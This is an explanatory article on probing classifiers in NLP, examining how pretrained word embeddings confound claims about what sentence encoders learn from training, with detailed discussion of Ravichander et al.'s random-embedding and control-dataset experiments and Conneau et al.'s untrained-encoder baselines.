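# Pretrained word embeddings as a confound in probing experiments, and the controls that separate them from the effects of training

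## What a probe reads, and where the information can come from

A probing experiment tests what information a neural network's internal vectors contain. A network that processes language turns each word or sentence into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and nobody can tell by looking at the numbers whether they record that a sentence is in the past tense. So researchers keep an already trained network unchanged and train a probe, a small classifier or regression, to predict a property such as tense from the vectors alone. If the probe predicts the tense of new sentences far more accurately than guessing would, the vectors contain information about tense.

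Researchers usually also want to know what the network learned from its task. A probe's result alone may not show this, because many networks in this literature start with word vectors that another system learned earlier from a large body of text. These vectors already carry a good deal of grammar and meaning, so much of what the probe finds may come from them rather than from training on the task.

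### Static word embeddings

A static word embedding represents a word with the same vector in every sentence. "Bank" has one vector, whether the sentence is about rivers or money. These vectors are learned from which words occur together, and the best-known sets are Word2Vec, GloVe and fastText. When researchers put these vectors in a network before training it on a new task, the vectors are called pretrained embeddings.

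*Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) describes two versions of Word2Vec. CBOW averages the vectors of the words around a gap and predicts the missing word, while skip-gram takes a word and predicts its neighbours. Both adjust the vectors after each error. The system starts with each word as only an index in a vocabulary, so it has no information about spelling, such as the shared "-ed" ending of "walked" and "jumped". But words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar vectors, and past-tense verbs share contexts because they tend to appear near "yesterday", "ago" and one another.

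Mikolov and colleagues tested their word vectors with analogies. For example, subtracting the vector for "walking" from the vector for "walked" and adding the vector for "swimming" should give a vector whose nearest word is "swam". The test had 10,675 grammatical questions and 8,869 questions about meaning, such as matching capitals to countries, and only an exact match counted as correct. With 320 million words of training text, CBOW vectors gave the right word for 64% of the grammatical questions and 24% of the meaning questions, and skip-gram vectors for 59% and 55%. The vectors therefore encode tense to a fair extent before anyone builds a network on top of them.

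How counts of neighbouring words can amount to meaning is easier to see in GloVe, which works from the counts directly. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, give the example of "ice" and "steam". In a corpus of six billion words, "solid" is 8.9 times as probable near "ice" as near "steam", while for "gas" the ratio is 0.085. For "water", which goes with both, and "fashion", which goes with neither, it is close to one. The ratios pick out the difference between the two words and cancel the rest. GloVe therefore fits the vectors so that

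wᵢ · uₖ + bᵢ + cₖ ≈ log Xᵢₖ

where Xᵢₖ is the number of times word k occurs near word i, wᵢ is the vector of word i, uₖ is a second vector for word k in its role as a neighbour, and b and c are constants for each word. Subtract the equation for "steam" from the one for "ice" and the logarithm of a ratio appears on the right, with the difference of two word vectors on the left. Differences in company become directions in space.

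A probe needs such directions, and there is now a theory of why they arise. In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) assume that each word has a list of binary attributes (feminine or masculine, noun or adjective) and that each attribute independently affects which words appear near it. The probability that two words occur together, divided by the product of their separate probabilities, is then a product with one factor per attribute, and its logarithm is a sum with one term per attribute. Vectors that approximate this table of logarithms are a constant plus a weighted sum of the attributes, so switching one attribute shifts the vector by the same amount for every word. If past tense is such an attribute, "walked" and "swam" differ from their present forms in the same direction, and a probe that has found this direction from some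 verbs can apply it to others. The theory also accounts for an earlier observation, that the king–queen analogy survives when one deletes from the corpus every co-occurrence of a masculine word with its feminine counterpart, because the attribute affects how a word co-occurs with the whole vocabulary. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) derives a similar result for quantities that vary continuously, showing that a linear readout can recover them from word vectors.

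One vector per word can hold only limited information. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) reports that linear probes on fastText vectors recovered a word's part of speech with an accuracy of 0.628 but explained only 3% of the variance in tree depth, which is how far down the sentence's grammatical tree a word sits. This is expected, because part of speech is largely a property of the word itself, while depth depends on the sentence. Unlike the other two sets, fastText builds a word's vector by summing vectors for its character sequences, so a tense ending such as "-ed" can contribute directly (Bojanowski, Grave and colleagues, 2016, *Enriching Word Vectors with Subword Information*). Researchers still produce static embeddings, and *A New Pair of GloVes* (Carlson, Bauer and Manning, 2025) documents a new English set trained on more recent text.

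### The encoder and the probe

The encoder is the part of a network above the word embeddings. It turns the sequence of word vectors into a vector for the sentence, or into contextual representations, which are vectors for each word that depend on the sentence around it. The encoder can add information that depends on word order and on how words combine. In "She says the train left", the main verb is "says", so the main clause is in the present tense, although the sentence also contains a past-tense verb. An average of the five word vectors is the same in any order, so it cannot show which verb is the main one. In "They read it every week" and "They read it last week", "read" has the same static vector, and only the neighbouring words show its tense.

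A good worked example is predicting the tense of the main verb, one of ten probing tasks for sentence encoders that Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) built in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\*, vector*. They took sentences of 5 to 28 words from a corpus of books and used an automatic parser to label each main verb present or past. The training set has 100,000 sentences and the test set 10,000, each split evenly between present and past. No main-verb form appears in both sets, so a probe trained on "walked" is tested on other forms, such as "swam".

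The researcher freezes an encoder that has learned to translate English into French, so its weights stay fixed while the probe trains, then runs the 100,000 sentences through it and stores one vector for each. The probe learns to map these vectors to labels. Its score is the percentage of the 10,000 test sentences that it labels correctly, and since half of them are past, always guessing one label would score 50. The score also has a rough ceiling. One author checked 200 test sentences by hand and found the parser's annotation correct in 85% of them, so a probe that scored 100 would be reproducing the parser's mistakes as well as the tense.

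A probe can be very simple. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), which probes modern language models for a word's base form and for inflections such as past tense and plural, uses a linear regression with the closed solution

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY

Each row of X is a vector from the network, each row of Y marks the correct label, and λ is a penalty that keeps the weights in W small. Multiplying a new vector by W gives a score for each label, and the probe predicts the label with the highest score. This probe finds a property only if the property lies along a direction in the space. The same work also trains a small neural network as a second probe, which can find curved boundaries too, but more of its success may come from what the probe itself learns.

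### What else could raise the score

The inference under test is that if a probe succeeds, training on task T produced the property. It is easy to make without noticing. Conneau and colleagues write that if the classifier succeeds, the encoder "is storing readable tense information", which concerns only what the vectors hold. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), the standard survey of the method, describes the usual reading in stronger terms, that the model has learned information relevant to the property. "Learned" is a claim about how the information got there, which the probe's score does not measure.

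Pretrained word embeddings are one alternative explanation for what a probe finds. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) write in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* that when a model uses such embeddings, a probe examines "the conflated results of two tasks": the task under study and the earlier one used to train the word vectors.

Another source is the architecture itself, with its weights at their random starting values. Random weights scramble a vector's coordinates but mostly keep different inputs distinct, and a probe trained on 100,000 examples can learn to read the scrambled version. Conneau and colleagues observe that an untrained encoder on top of pretrained embeddings is a random projection of those embeddings. Some architectures also mix in information about word order without any training.

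The probe can also learn the labels itself instead of reading them from the representation. If the label depends only on the word, the probe can memorise that "of" is a preposition, as long as it can recognise "of" from the representation. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) calls it a confounding factor when a large probe "learns the task" in this way. A common check is the control task, which assigns random labels to word types and measures how well the probe learns them. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) runs one for parts of speech. Uneven labels can also inflate a probe's score. If 80% of the test sentences were in the past tense, a probe that always answered "past" would score 80%, which is why papers report a majority baseline.

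Conneau and colleagues used different main verbs in the training and test sets, which stops the probe from memorising those verbs but not from using the other verbs in the sentence. In 95.2% of their test sentences, the tense of the main verb is also the most common tense in the sentence, and in a classifier given only word counts, the strongest evidence for the past tense came from verbs like "sensed", "lied" and "announced". More importantly, the separation offers no protection against pretrained embeddings, because their shared direction lets the probe generalise from verbs it has seen to verbs it has not.

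When researchers infer an effect of training on T from a probe's score, a confound is anything else that contributes to the score and that their comparison does not hold fixed. In an observational study, a confounder is a common cause of the supposed cause and the effect, but here the researchers decide which network gets trained, so the problem comes from the comparison they choose. Comparing a trained network with a majority baseline holds nothing fixed, because the network has pretrained embeddings, an architecture and a probe that can memorise, and the baseline has none of these.

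### Two embeddings, two encoders

The remedy is to vary the embeddings and the encoder's training separately. The embeddings can be pretrained or random, and the encoder can be trained or untrained, which gives four networks of the same architecture, all evaluated with the same probe and test sentences. The accuracies in the following table are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

| | Encoder trained on T | Untrained encoder |
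|---|---|---|
| Pretrained embeddings | 86 | 84 |
| Random embeddings | 63 | 56 |

Suppose the majority baseline is 50. A researcher who had only the top left cell would credit training on T with 86 − 50 = 36 points. The cell to its right shows that the same network scores 84 without training on T, so training adds only 2 points with pretrained embeddings. With random embeddings, it adds 63 − 56 = 7. Replacing random embeddings with pretrained ones adds 28 points for an untrained encoder and 23 for a trained one. The remaining 6 points, from 50 to 56, come from probing an untrained encoder with random embeddings. Each word still has a different random vector, so the probe itself can learn which words go with which tense.

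Training adds 7 points in one row and 2 in the other. The difference, 2 − 7 = −5, is the interaction, and a negative interaction most naturally suggests that two sources supply the same information. Suppose that, in every 100 sentences, training on T settles the tense of 7 that the wholly random network gets wrong, and that pretrained embeddings already settle 5 of those 7. Training can then add only 2 when the embeddings are pretrained. Training on T did add information about tense to the network with random embeddings, but in the network with pretrained embeddings it either added little or added information that made little difference to the score.

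A negative interaction can also come from a high starting score, which leaves less room to improve. A score of 84 leaves 16 points of error to remove, while a score of 56 leaves 44. Training removes an eighth of the error in the top row and about a sixth in the bottom row, so the two effects look much more alike as shares of the remaining error. Chance also affects the scores. With 10,000 test sentences, the sampling error of a difference such as 86 − 84 is about half a point, but this leaves out the variation between encoders trained from different random starts, which can be measured only by training several.

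The result therefore has no single percentage "due to embeddings". Of the 36 points above the baseline, we can credit the embeddings with 28 (78%) if we add them to the random network before the training, or with 23 (64%) if we add them after. Averaging the two orders gives 71%, but this is only a convention for dividing what the sources share, and the four accuracies give no reason to prefer it. The two effects of training are better reported side by side, since they answer different questions. Training on T adds 2 points to the network that people actually use, and 7 points to a network with no help from earlier training.

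What these numbers mean also depends on whether the word embeddings are frozen while the encoder trains. Some experimenters freeze them, as Conneau and colleagues did, and others let training change them, as Ravichander and colleagues did. If the embeddings can change, the effect of training includes whatever T does to the word vectors. If they also start out random, this may be much of the effect, because the network must learn its word vectors from T's data.

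### Presence, origin and use

The four-cell design shows where the tense information in the vectors came from. People often confuse this with two other questions, whether the information is present at all and whether the network uses it.

In Belinkov's notation, f is the network, trained on a dataset D_O for its own task, and g is the probe, trained on a second dataset D_P to predict the property from the vectors that f produces. The probe's performance depends on all four. If f starts from pretrained embeddings, performance also depends on the text used to train them, which the notation does not show separately. A score such as 87.8, Belinkov's example, is therefore neither high nor low until there is something to compare it with. A good score does show that the property is present in the vectors, but only in the sense that a probe of this kind, with this much data, can predict it from them.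 Since f computes its vectors from the sentence, they cannot contain more information about a property such as tense than the sentence did, but f can change how easily a simple probe extracts that information.

The network f uses a feature only if that feature affects f's output. Because the probe is trained separately from the network, it may rely on a feature that the network does not use. Testing for use requires intervening in the vectors and checking whether the output changes. The results that Belinkov reviews do not agree. Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for grammatical number to adjust a language model's internal states, and the model got better at making verbs agree with their subjects on examples designed to test this. Elazar and colleagues removed properties such as part of speech from a model's vectors, and found that a property being easy to probe did not reliably mean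 that removing it hurt the model's performance.

Whether a network uses a piece of information is a separate question from whether training produced it. A translation network may get its tense information entirely from pretrained embeddings and still depend on it to choose the French verb form. Training may also make a property easier for a probe to read as a side effect, even though the property has no bearing on the output. Ravichander and colleagues allow that a probe can show what a representation contains, however the information got there. That may be all that matters to an engineer who wants to feed the vectors to another system.

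Whether pretrained embeddings are a confound depends on the claim. They are a confound if the claim is that training on translation taught an encoder about tense, because they came from separate training. But if the claim is only that the finished system represents tense, the embeddings are part of that system, and subtracting their contribution would answer a different question. Two 2015 papers, by Köhn and by Gupta and colleagues, were perhaps the first probing studies, and they trained classifiers on static embeddings specifically to learn what the embeddings contained.

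Large language models differ slightly because their word vectors usually have no earlier training. The model's embedding table, whose output is layer 0, starts at random and learns along with every other layer. A probe at layer 0 therefore separates what the model looks up for each token from what its later layers compute. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), for example, a probe for ten emotions scores 63.6% at layer 11 and 54.5% on the token embeddings alone, where chance is 10%. Both scores show that the model's vectors carry information about emotion, but only the nine-point difference can be attributed to the later layers. The 54.5% is not evidence against the claim that training the language model produced the information, since the same training produced the embedding table. It is not good evidence for that claim either, because a classifier given only weighted word counts reached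 54.6%.

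## Inference-trained sentence encoders with and without pretrained embeddings

Ravichander and colleagues trained each encoder twice, once from GloVe vectors and once from random ones, and gave both versions the same probing tasks to measure how much pretrained embeddings contribute to a probe's score. The paper appeared as a preprint in 2020 and at EACL, a computational linguistics conference, in April 2021.

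The training task was natural language inference, in which a network receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. Grammar plausibly matters here, since "He lived in Rome" does not entail "He lives in Rome". But even if a probe can read tense from an inference-trained encoder, the encoder did not necessarily learn tense because inference requires it. Conneau and colleagues published such probing scores in 2018. One of their encoders, trained on about a million inference pairs, scored 86.7 on tense, 80.7 on subject number (whether the subject of the main clause is singular or plural) and 80.3 on object number. They argued for probing partly because complex tasks make it "difficult to pinpoint the information a model is relying upon".

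### Four encoders, two starting points

Ravichander and colleagues trained four encoders on MultiNLI, a set of 392,702 sentence pairs. The simplest is a bag of words, which represents a sentence as the sum of its word vectors. (They call it CBOW, but it is not the Word2Vec training method of that name.) The other three use a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads the sentence from both ends and produces a vector for each word. They differ only in how they reduce these vectors to one. One keeps the last vector, another averages them all, and the third takes the largest value in each dimension.

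The encoder converts the premise and the hypothesis separately into vectors p and h. A classifier receives p, h, their difference and their element-wise product, and picks one of the three answers. Training on the classifier's errors updates both the encoder and the word vectors. The researchers then freeze the network and use Conneau and colleagues' data to probe it for tense, subject number and object number. The majority baseline is 50% for each property.

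| Encoder | Starting word vectors | Inference | Tense | Subject number | Object number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | GloVe | 62.21 | 83.74 | 76.91 | 75.40 |
| Bag of words | Random | 56.98 | 60.14 | 67.01 | 64.71 |
| BiLSTM, average | GloVe | 70.05 | 82.48 | 76.53 | 72.29 |
| BiLSTM, average | Random | 63.33 | 61.40 | 67.68 | 63.87 |
| BiLSTM, maximum | GloVe | 68.67 | 78.34 | 73.96 | 68.53 |
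| BiLSTM, maximum | Random | 62.78 | 62.89 | 69.51 | 62.84 |
| BiLSTM, last | GloVe | 68.32 | 74.61 | 71.82 | 69.27 |
| BiLSTM, last | Random | 62.14 | 62.96 | 67.45 | 61.32 |

Always guessing the most common answer scores 36.5 on inference. The paper lists three inference accuracies for each model, one beside each property, and the table above shows the first. The three differ by less than a point for every model. They may come from separate training runs, in which case they roughly indicate how much chance affects the inference scores. The paper reports each probing score only once.

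Every probing score is 4.4 to 23.6 points lower with random vectors than with pretrained ones. The average drop is 18 points for tense, 7 for subject number and 8 for object number. The drop is probably largest for tense because the main verb nearly always has the same tense as most other verbs in its sentence, so vectors that mark each word's tense are almost enough to predict it. The subject's number matches the most common number in the sentence in only 75.9% of test sentences, and the object's in 78.7%, because a singular subject often appears with plural nouns.

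The differences between encoders also suggest that the probing results depend on the embeddings. With GloVe vectors, the bag of words is the worst of the four at inference but the best on all three probing tasks, even though training can improve only its word vectors. The BiLSTM that keeps only its last vector is 6 points better at inference than the bag of words and 9 points worse on tense. With random vectors, the four encoders are within 3.4 points of one another on every property. So the encoders seem to differ mainly in how much of GloVe's information they pass on to the probe.

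### Why the scores fall

Ravichander and colleagues take the drop as evidence that the probe measures the combined effect of inference training and GloVe pretraining. They leave open how much of the information in GloVe the encoder would also have learned from inference training alone.

Because of this overlap, Ravichander and colleagues also find an older control insufficient. In *No Training Required*, Wieting and Kiela (2019) ran pretrained embeddings through encoders with random weights to see how much an encoder gains from training. Ravichander and colleagues grant that such encoders measure the effect of the embeddings "to some extent", but object that the method does not isolate the main task. A random encoder on top of GloVe still uses GloVe, as does an average of GloVe vectors. If the random encoder matches a trained one, we know that training added little to the embeddings, but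 not what a network would have learned from training without them.

Random embeddings remove the effect of earlier training, but they also lower the network's inference accuracy by 5 to 7 points in every case. For the averaging BiLSTM, accuracy falls from 70.05 to 63.33. In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) found a similar loss in a larger network, the transformer language model RoBERTa. It reached 65.7 when trained on MultiNLI with all its weights initially random, against 86.1 when it had first learned from ordinary text. When the words in each sentence of that text were shuffled, it reached 82.6, so word co-occurrence, which GloVe also learns from, recovered about 17 of the 20 lost points without normal word order.

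One objection to the comparison is that inference training may teach tense, and the random-embedding networks may encode less information about tense because they learned inference less well. The drop would then partly reflect poorer learning of the task.

The paper's own results make this unlikely to be the main explanation. The bag of words with GloVe and the last-vector BiLSTM with random embeddings score almost the same on inference, 62.21 and 62.14, but they score 83.74 and 62.96 on tense. The comparison is imperfect because the architectures differ, but a 21-point gap on tense is hard to explain by how well each network learned inference.

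More evidence comes from networks that Ravichander and colleagues trained on smaller samples of MultiNLI for another part of the study. The samples had 69,652 pairs for the networks probed for tense, 102,452 for subject number and 43,178 for object number. If the networks learned about tense and number from inference training, those trained on less data should score lower. With GloVe vectors, the BiLSTMs trained on the smaller samples scored higher in all nine comparisons, by 4.4 points on average. For example, the last-vector BiLSTM scored 81.52 on subject number when trained on the smaller sample and 71.82 when trained on the full set. The paper does not discuss this pattern and reports no repeated runs to test it, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But the pattern suggests that inference training can make the information in GloVe harder for a probe to read. It also agrees with Conneau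 and colleagues' finding that encoders with random weights on top of fastText did at least as well as inference-trained ones on some of these tasks.

Another problem with random embeddings is that training adjusts only the vectors of words that occur in the training data. *Mapping Unseen Words to Task-Trained Embedding Spaces* (2015) addresses this in a parser that starts from pretrained vectors and updates them during training. Words missing from the parser's training data keep their pretrained vectors, so a function learned from the words that did occur moves these vectors to where training would probably have put them. An unseen word in that parser at least starts with a pretrained vector, whereas in a network with random embeddings its vector is random. Even a word that occurs two or three times in MultiNLI has a vector that is still mostly random in such a network.

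The probing sentences come from a collection of books, so they will contain words that are rare or absent in MultiNLI. Conneau and colleagues gave the handling of such words as one reason for using pretrained embeddings. Some of the drop therefore reflects MultiNLI's vocabulary, regardless of what inference training may teach about the words in it. The published scores don't show how much, but one could find out by repeating the probing test with only sentences whose words are all frequent in MultiNLI.

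MultiNLI's poor coverage of English words is a fair reason to doubt that training on it gave an encoder its knowledge of tense in English sentences generally. If the claim is instead that a network learns tense by learning inference, the small vocabulary is a limit of the dataset rather than the task, and the random-embedding scores may understate what a network can learn from the task.

### The points that remain

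With random embeddings, the scores are still between 10.1 and 19.5 points above the majority baseline. GloVe cannot explain this margin, but the paper does not show that inference training does, because it reports results for pretrained and random embeddings only with a trained encoder. The appendix, on attempts to remove a property from the vectors, does not report an untrained encoder with random embeddings either.

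Such a network would probably score above 50. The bag of words shows why most clearly. Suppose that the probe is linear. It then multiplies the sentence vector by a list of weights u, and because the sentence vector is a sum,

u · (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) = u · v₁ + u · v₂ + … + u · vₙ

The probe scores each word as u · vᵢ and predicts "past" when the total is high enough. If the word vectors are random and have 300 dimensions, u can be set to give up to 300 words any scores. That is enough for many common words, and words such as "was" and "is" reveal the tense of many sentences. A verb absent from the probe's training data adds only noise, because its score is as likely to be positive as negative. With GloVe vectors, past-tense verbs share a direction, so the probe would also score most new verbs correctly.

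So starting with random embeddings should lower the score a long way, but not to 50, even in an untrained network. The score can stay above 50 even when the training and test sentences have different target words. For subject number, this separation keeps the same noun from being the subject in both sets, but the verb agrees with the subject, and "is" and "are" can occur in both. This may be why subject number has the highest scores of the three once the embeddings are random.

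Word counts give some idea of how well a probe could score using common words. Conneau and colleagues trained a classifier on weighted word counts, without word vectors. It scored 68.9 on subject number and 64.0 on object number, about the same as the random-embedding encoders, and 77.7 on tense, well above them. None of the random-embedding scores is therefore much higher than a classifier can reach by learning from the probing sentences alone.

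With random embeddings, the networks trained on all of MultiNLI scored lower than those trained on smaller samples of it in ten of twelve comparisons, and 0.8 points lower on average over all twelve. For the averaging BiLSTM, the tense score fell from 63.75 with 69,652 pairs to 61.40 with 392,702. If inference training supplied the remaining points, four to nine times as much of it should have supplied more of them. It seems more likely that most of these points have little to do with inference and come from word identities that the encoder has not destroyed, although inference training may teach what it can about tense within the first few tens of thousands of pairs and nothing afterwards.

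The conclusions also differ by property. Depending on the encoder, replacing GloVe with random vectors removes 47% to 70% of the score above the baseline for tense and 19% to 37% for subject number. The claim that the embeddings explain the probing results is therefore roughly right for tense in three of the four encoders. For subject number, most of the score above the baseline remains without GloVe, and its origin is unknown.

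### Training data in which the property cannot help

Ravichander and colleagues also asked whether a network encodes a property because its task requires it. They built "control datasets" in which the property has the same value in every example. For tense, they kept only the MultiNLI pairs in which the main verbs of both premise and hypothesis are in the past tense. For subject number, they kept pairs in which both subjects are singular, and for object number, pairs in which both objects are singular. They chose past and singular because these values left the most pairs to train on.

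If every main verb is in the past tense, tense cannot help distinguish entailment from contradiction. In the paper's notation, P(T | L) = P(T), where T is the answer and L is the property. Belinkov, also an author of this study, lists control datasets separately from control tasks in his survey. A control task tests the probe, whereas a control dataset changes what the network learns from.

To keep the amount of training equal, the researchers compared each control dataset with a sample of ordinary MultiNLI of the same size. In each cell of the table below, the first score comes from the ordinary pairs and the second from pairs with the property held constant.

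| Encoder | Starting word vectors | Tense | Subject number | Object number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | GloVe | 82.36 / 82.20 | 76.55 / 75.69 | 75.49 / 74.38 |
| BiLSTM, average | GloVe | 82.93 / 82.79 | 79.53 / 78.81 | 76.11 / 75.48 |
| BiLSTM, maximum | GloVe | 81.14 / 81.04 | 78.56 / 79.51 | 74.79 / 72.44 |
| BiLSTM, last | GloVe | 80.43 / 78.44 | 81.52 / 78.90 | 72.65 / 72.82 |
| Bag of words | Random | 61.33 / 61.37 | 67.32 / 67.02 | 63.63 / 63.84 |
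| BiLSTM, average | Random | 63.75 / 63.07 | 68.50 / 69.12 | 63.89 / 63.77 |
| BiLSTM, maximum | Random | 61.05 / 61.53 | 70.32 / 70.60 | 64.68 / 64.26 |
| BiLSTM, last | Random | 63.88 / 62.88 | 69.09 / 68.80 | 63.86 / 61.96 |

With GloVe, the two scores differ by at most 2.6 points, so a probe can read tense almost as well from a network that did not need it for its training task. This alone is weak evidence about the task, because GloVe vectors already contain tense before inference training. The rows with random embeddings are the better test. (The paper's caption calls these embeddings pretrained, but its text and row labels show that they are random.) With random embeddings, the two scores differ by at most 1.9 points and by 0.53 on average, and the networks trained on ordinary pairs score higher in only seven of twelve cases. With 10,000 test sentences, sampling error alone is about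 0.7 points for such a difference.

The networks trained with a constant property also learned inference. On development pairs with the same constant property, they beat the networks trained on ordinary pairs in eleven of the twelve random-embedding comparisons. The probe recovered about as much information about tense and number from them as from the networks trained on ordinary pairs.

The paper calls such properties incidentally encoded, meaning that the vectors contain them although the task does not need them. If a probe can recover tense as easily when it is useless for the task as when it might be useful, a good tense score cannot show that the network needs tense. Researchers had often inferred such needs from probing results.

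However, the control is imperfect. The researchers used a parser and a few rules to find pairs with the right tense or number, but the resulting labels matched those in Conneau and colleagues' probing data for only 88% to 89% of sentences. Some present-tense pairs must therefore have got into the past-tense set. The filter also checks only the main verb. In "She said that he works nights", the main verb is past but "works" is present, and whether a hypothesis follows may depend on the tense of "works". A network trained on such sentences could still benefit from distinguishing present from past.

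There is also no measurement of how often tense determines the label of an ordinary MultiNLI pair. If it rarely does, tense is about equally useful in the ordinary and the filtered data, and similar probing scores are to be expected. Ravichander and colleagues acknowledge that for most real datasets nobody knows exactly which linguistic abilities the task requires, or to what extent.

### A task with known requirements

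They therefore invented a task whose requirements are known. Premise and hypothesis are strings of the letters a, b and c, at most 30 letters long, and the premise entails the hypothesis if both start with the same letter. The letter c never comes first, so the task can be solved without it. In one version of the data, the researchers inserted c into a random half of the strings. In three others, the presence of c was related to the first letter or to the answer. A BiLSTM learned the task perfectly in each case. The researchers trained a probe with one hidden layer of 200 units to detect whether a string contained c. Its accuracy was 90.3% when c was random noise and between 91.1% and 100% in the other versions, against a majority baseline of 50.2%. Pretrained embeddings can hardly explain this, since any three distinct vectors would represent three letters equally well.

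The researchers then tried to remove the unneeded letter, c, from the vectors by adding a second classifier that learned to detect c during training and adjusting the encoder to make this classifier fail. When c was random noise, the added classifier fell to chance or below, but a new probe trained afterwards still detected c with at least 94.5% accuracy, higher than the 90.3% before the attempt. Removal sometimes worked better in the other versions, and in one setting the new probe's accuracy fell to 62.3%. One classifier's failure therefore does not show that the information is gone. The size of the sentence vector also seems to matter, since probes detected c less well in smaller vectors while the network still solved the task.

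Like the main experiment, the letter experiment lacks an untrained network as a control. A BiLSTM updates its state at every letter, so even with random weights, a c somewhere in the string will change the final vector, and a probe might detect that change. According to the paper's abstract, models "learn to encode" properties that their task does not need, but the experiments show only that the vectors of trained models contain these properties.

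The random-embedding control is most useful for limiting how much can be credited to inference training alone. Encoders trained on all of MultiNLI without GloVe score 60 to 63 on tense, so a score above 80 is not evidence that inference training taught the network tense. Even the 60 to 63 may not come from inference training. Checking that requires the score of the same encoder with random vectors before any training, which would have taken the least compute of these networks to test.

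## Untrained encoders on top of pretrained embeddings

By 2018, Conneau and colleagues had probed an untrained control for each of their encoders, with random encoder weights but pretrained word vectors. Comparing these controls with the trained versions shows what training adds to a network that already has pretrained embeddings, as many sentence encoders of the time did.

### One set of word vectors, eight versions of each encoder

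Three of the paper's ten probing tasks cover tense, subject number and object number. Two cover surface properties: the sentence's length and which of 1,000 mid-frequency words it contains. Three cover syntax: whether two neighbouring words have swapped places, how deep the parse tree is, and which sequence of phrases forms its top level. In the "semantic odd man out" (SOMO) task, the probe must detect whether another noun or verb has replaced one of the original words. In the last task, it must detect whether two coordinated clauses have changed places.

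Conneau and colleagues used three architectures. BiLSTM-last keeps a recurrent network's last vector, and BiLSTM-max takes the largest value in each dimension over all the words. The third, a convolutional network, combines each word with its neighbours through eight layers and then also takes the maximum. They left one version of each architecture untrained and trained seven others to judge inferences, to translate English into French, German or Finnish, to reproduce the input sentence, to write out its parse tree, or to predict the next sentence.

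Every version receives the same frozen 300-dimensional fastText vectors, so the difference between a trained and an untrained version's scores measures only the effect of training on the encoder. Both scores still include the embeddings' contribution, because freezing the vectors only keeps the encoder's input the same.

### What the untrained encoder changes

| Sentence vector | Tense | Subject number | Object number |
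|---|---|---|---|
| Majority baseline | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Word counts, no embeddings | 77.7 | 68.9 | 64.0 |
| Bag of vectors | 89.1 | 82.1 | 79.8 |
| BiLSTM-max, untrained | 89.2 | 85.8 | 81.9 |
| BiLSTM-max, inference | 86.7 | 80.7 | 80.3 |
| BiLSTM-max, reproducing the sentence | 86.4 | 87.0 | 83.5 |
| BiLSTM-max, English to French | 89.5 | 90.3 | 89.1 |
| BiLSTM-max, parse trees | 90.9 | 95.1 | 95.1 |

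If the paper had left out the untrained encoder, readers would naturally have concluded that an encoder learns grammar by learning to judge inferences. On tense, the inference-trained encoder scores 37 points above guessing and 9 points above a classifier given only word counts. It beats the same classifier by 12 points on subject number and 16 points on object number.

But the untrained encoder scores higher than the inference-trained one on all three properties, by 2.5, 5.1 and 1.6 points, and on each of the other seven tasks. Sampling error for such a difference is about half a point. On these figures, inference training added nothing that the probes can detect and made some of fastText's information harder for them to extract. Comparison with the bag of vectors would have shown part of this problem, since the bag of vectors scores higher than the inference-trained encoder on tense and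 subject number, though not on object number.

The probes test only ten properties, and training did help on a separate entailment dataset, where a classifier reached 84.5% with vectors from the inference-trained encoder and 80.8% with vectors from the untrained one.

Training the encoder to translate English to French adds only 0.3 points on tense, but 4.5 on subject number and 7.2 on object number. The German and Finnish versions gain similar amounts on number. The encoder trained to reproduce its input used English sentences from the same collection of parliamentary proceedings, but gained only 1.2 points on subject number and 1.6 on object number. Learning to reproduce those sentences is therefore not enough to produce most of the gain, and something about translating them matters.

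Training on translation may add less information about number than about grammatical roles. The pretrained word vectors already mark "teacher" as singular and "students" as plural. In "The teacher praised the students", a probe for object number also needs information about which noun is the object, and an average of the vectors doesn't contain it. A translation encoder has to track who did what to whom, and this would raise the number scores even if the encoder learned nothing new about plurals.

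The small gain on tense is hard to interpret because the untrained encoder left little room for improvement. The parse-tree encoder learned from the output of the same parser that labelled the probing data, so its scores roughly indicate the highest this architecture can reach. It scored 90.9 on tense, only 1.7 points above the untrained encoder, compared with gaps of 9.3 points on subject number and 13.2 on object number. The German translation encoder closed most of the tense gap, scoring 90.5. We can hardly tell from these data whether translation teaches tense, though they can show that fastText is enough for a high tense score.

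The results also depend somewhat on the probe. The scores above come from a small neural network. With logistic regression, a linear probe, the French encoder falls slightly below the untrained one on tense (87.8 against 88.7), and its lead on object number shrinks from 7.2 points to 4.6. The inference-trained encoder stays below the untrained one on all ten tasks.

### When the untrained encoder is too weak a baseline

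An untrained encoder can also make training look more effective than it was. The untrained convolutional network scores 78.2 on tense, 72.2 on subject number and 70.9 on object number, which is 9 to 11 points below a plain average of its input vectors. Its random layers lose much of the information in the fastText vectors, or at least make it harder for the probe to recover. Inference training raises the scores by 3 to 5 points, to 81.3, 77.5 and 74.4, but the trained network still scores below the vector average.

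BiLSTM-last has a similar problem. Training on French translation raises its object number score from 74.7 to 89.5, but the bag of vectors, which just averages the encoder's input, scores 79.8. The first 5 points of the nearly 15-point gain therefore only bring the encoder up to that baseline. Training may simply have taught it to stop losing information about earlier words by the time it reaches the last one.

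A trained encoder therefore has to beat both the untrained encoder and the bag of vectors before its score is evidence that it learned something about the property. If it beats only the untrained encoder, it may merely have learned to preserve the information in its input embeddings.

### Why an average of word vectors does so well

No main-verb form appears in both the training and test sets, but the bag of vectors still does well on tense because the other verbs in a sentence nearly always share the main verb's tense. When a sentence has only one verb and it is unfamiliar, the probe has to rely on the direction that past-tense verbs share.

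A Naive Bayes classifier given only word counts measures how well familiar words alone predict the labels. It adds up the evidence from each word as if the words were independent, and a verb absent from its training data contributes nothing. It scores 11 points below the bag of vectors on tense, 13 on subject number and 16 on object number. Much of this gap probably arises because pretrained vectors place unfamiliar words near familiar ones, although a better classifier of word counts might narrow it.

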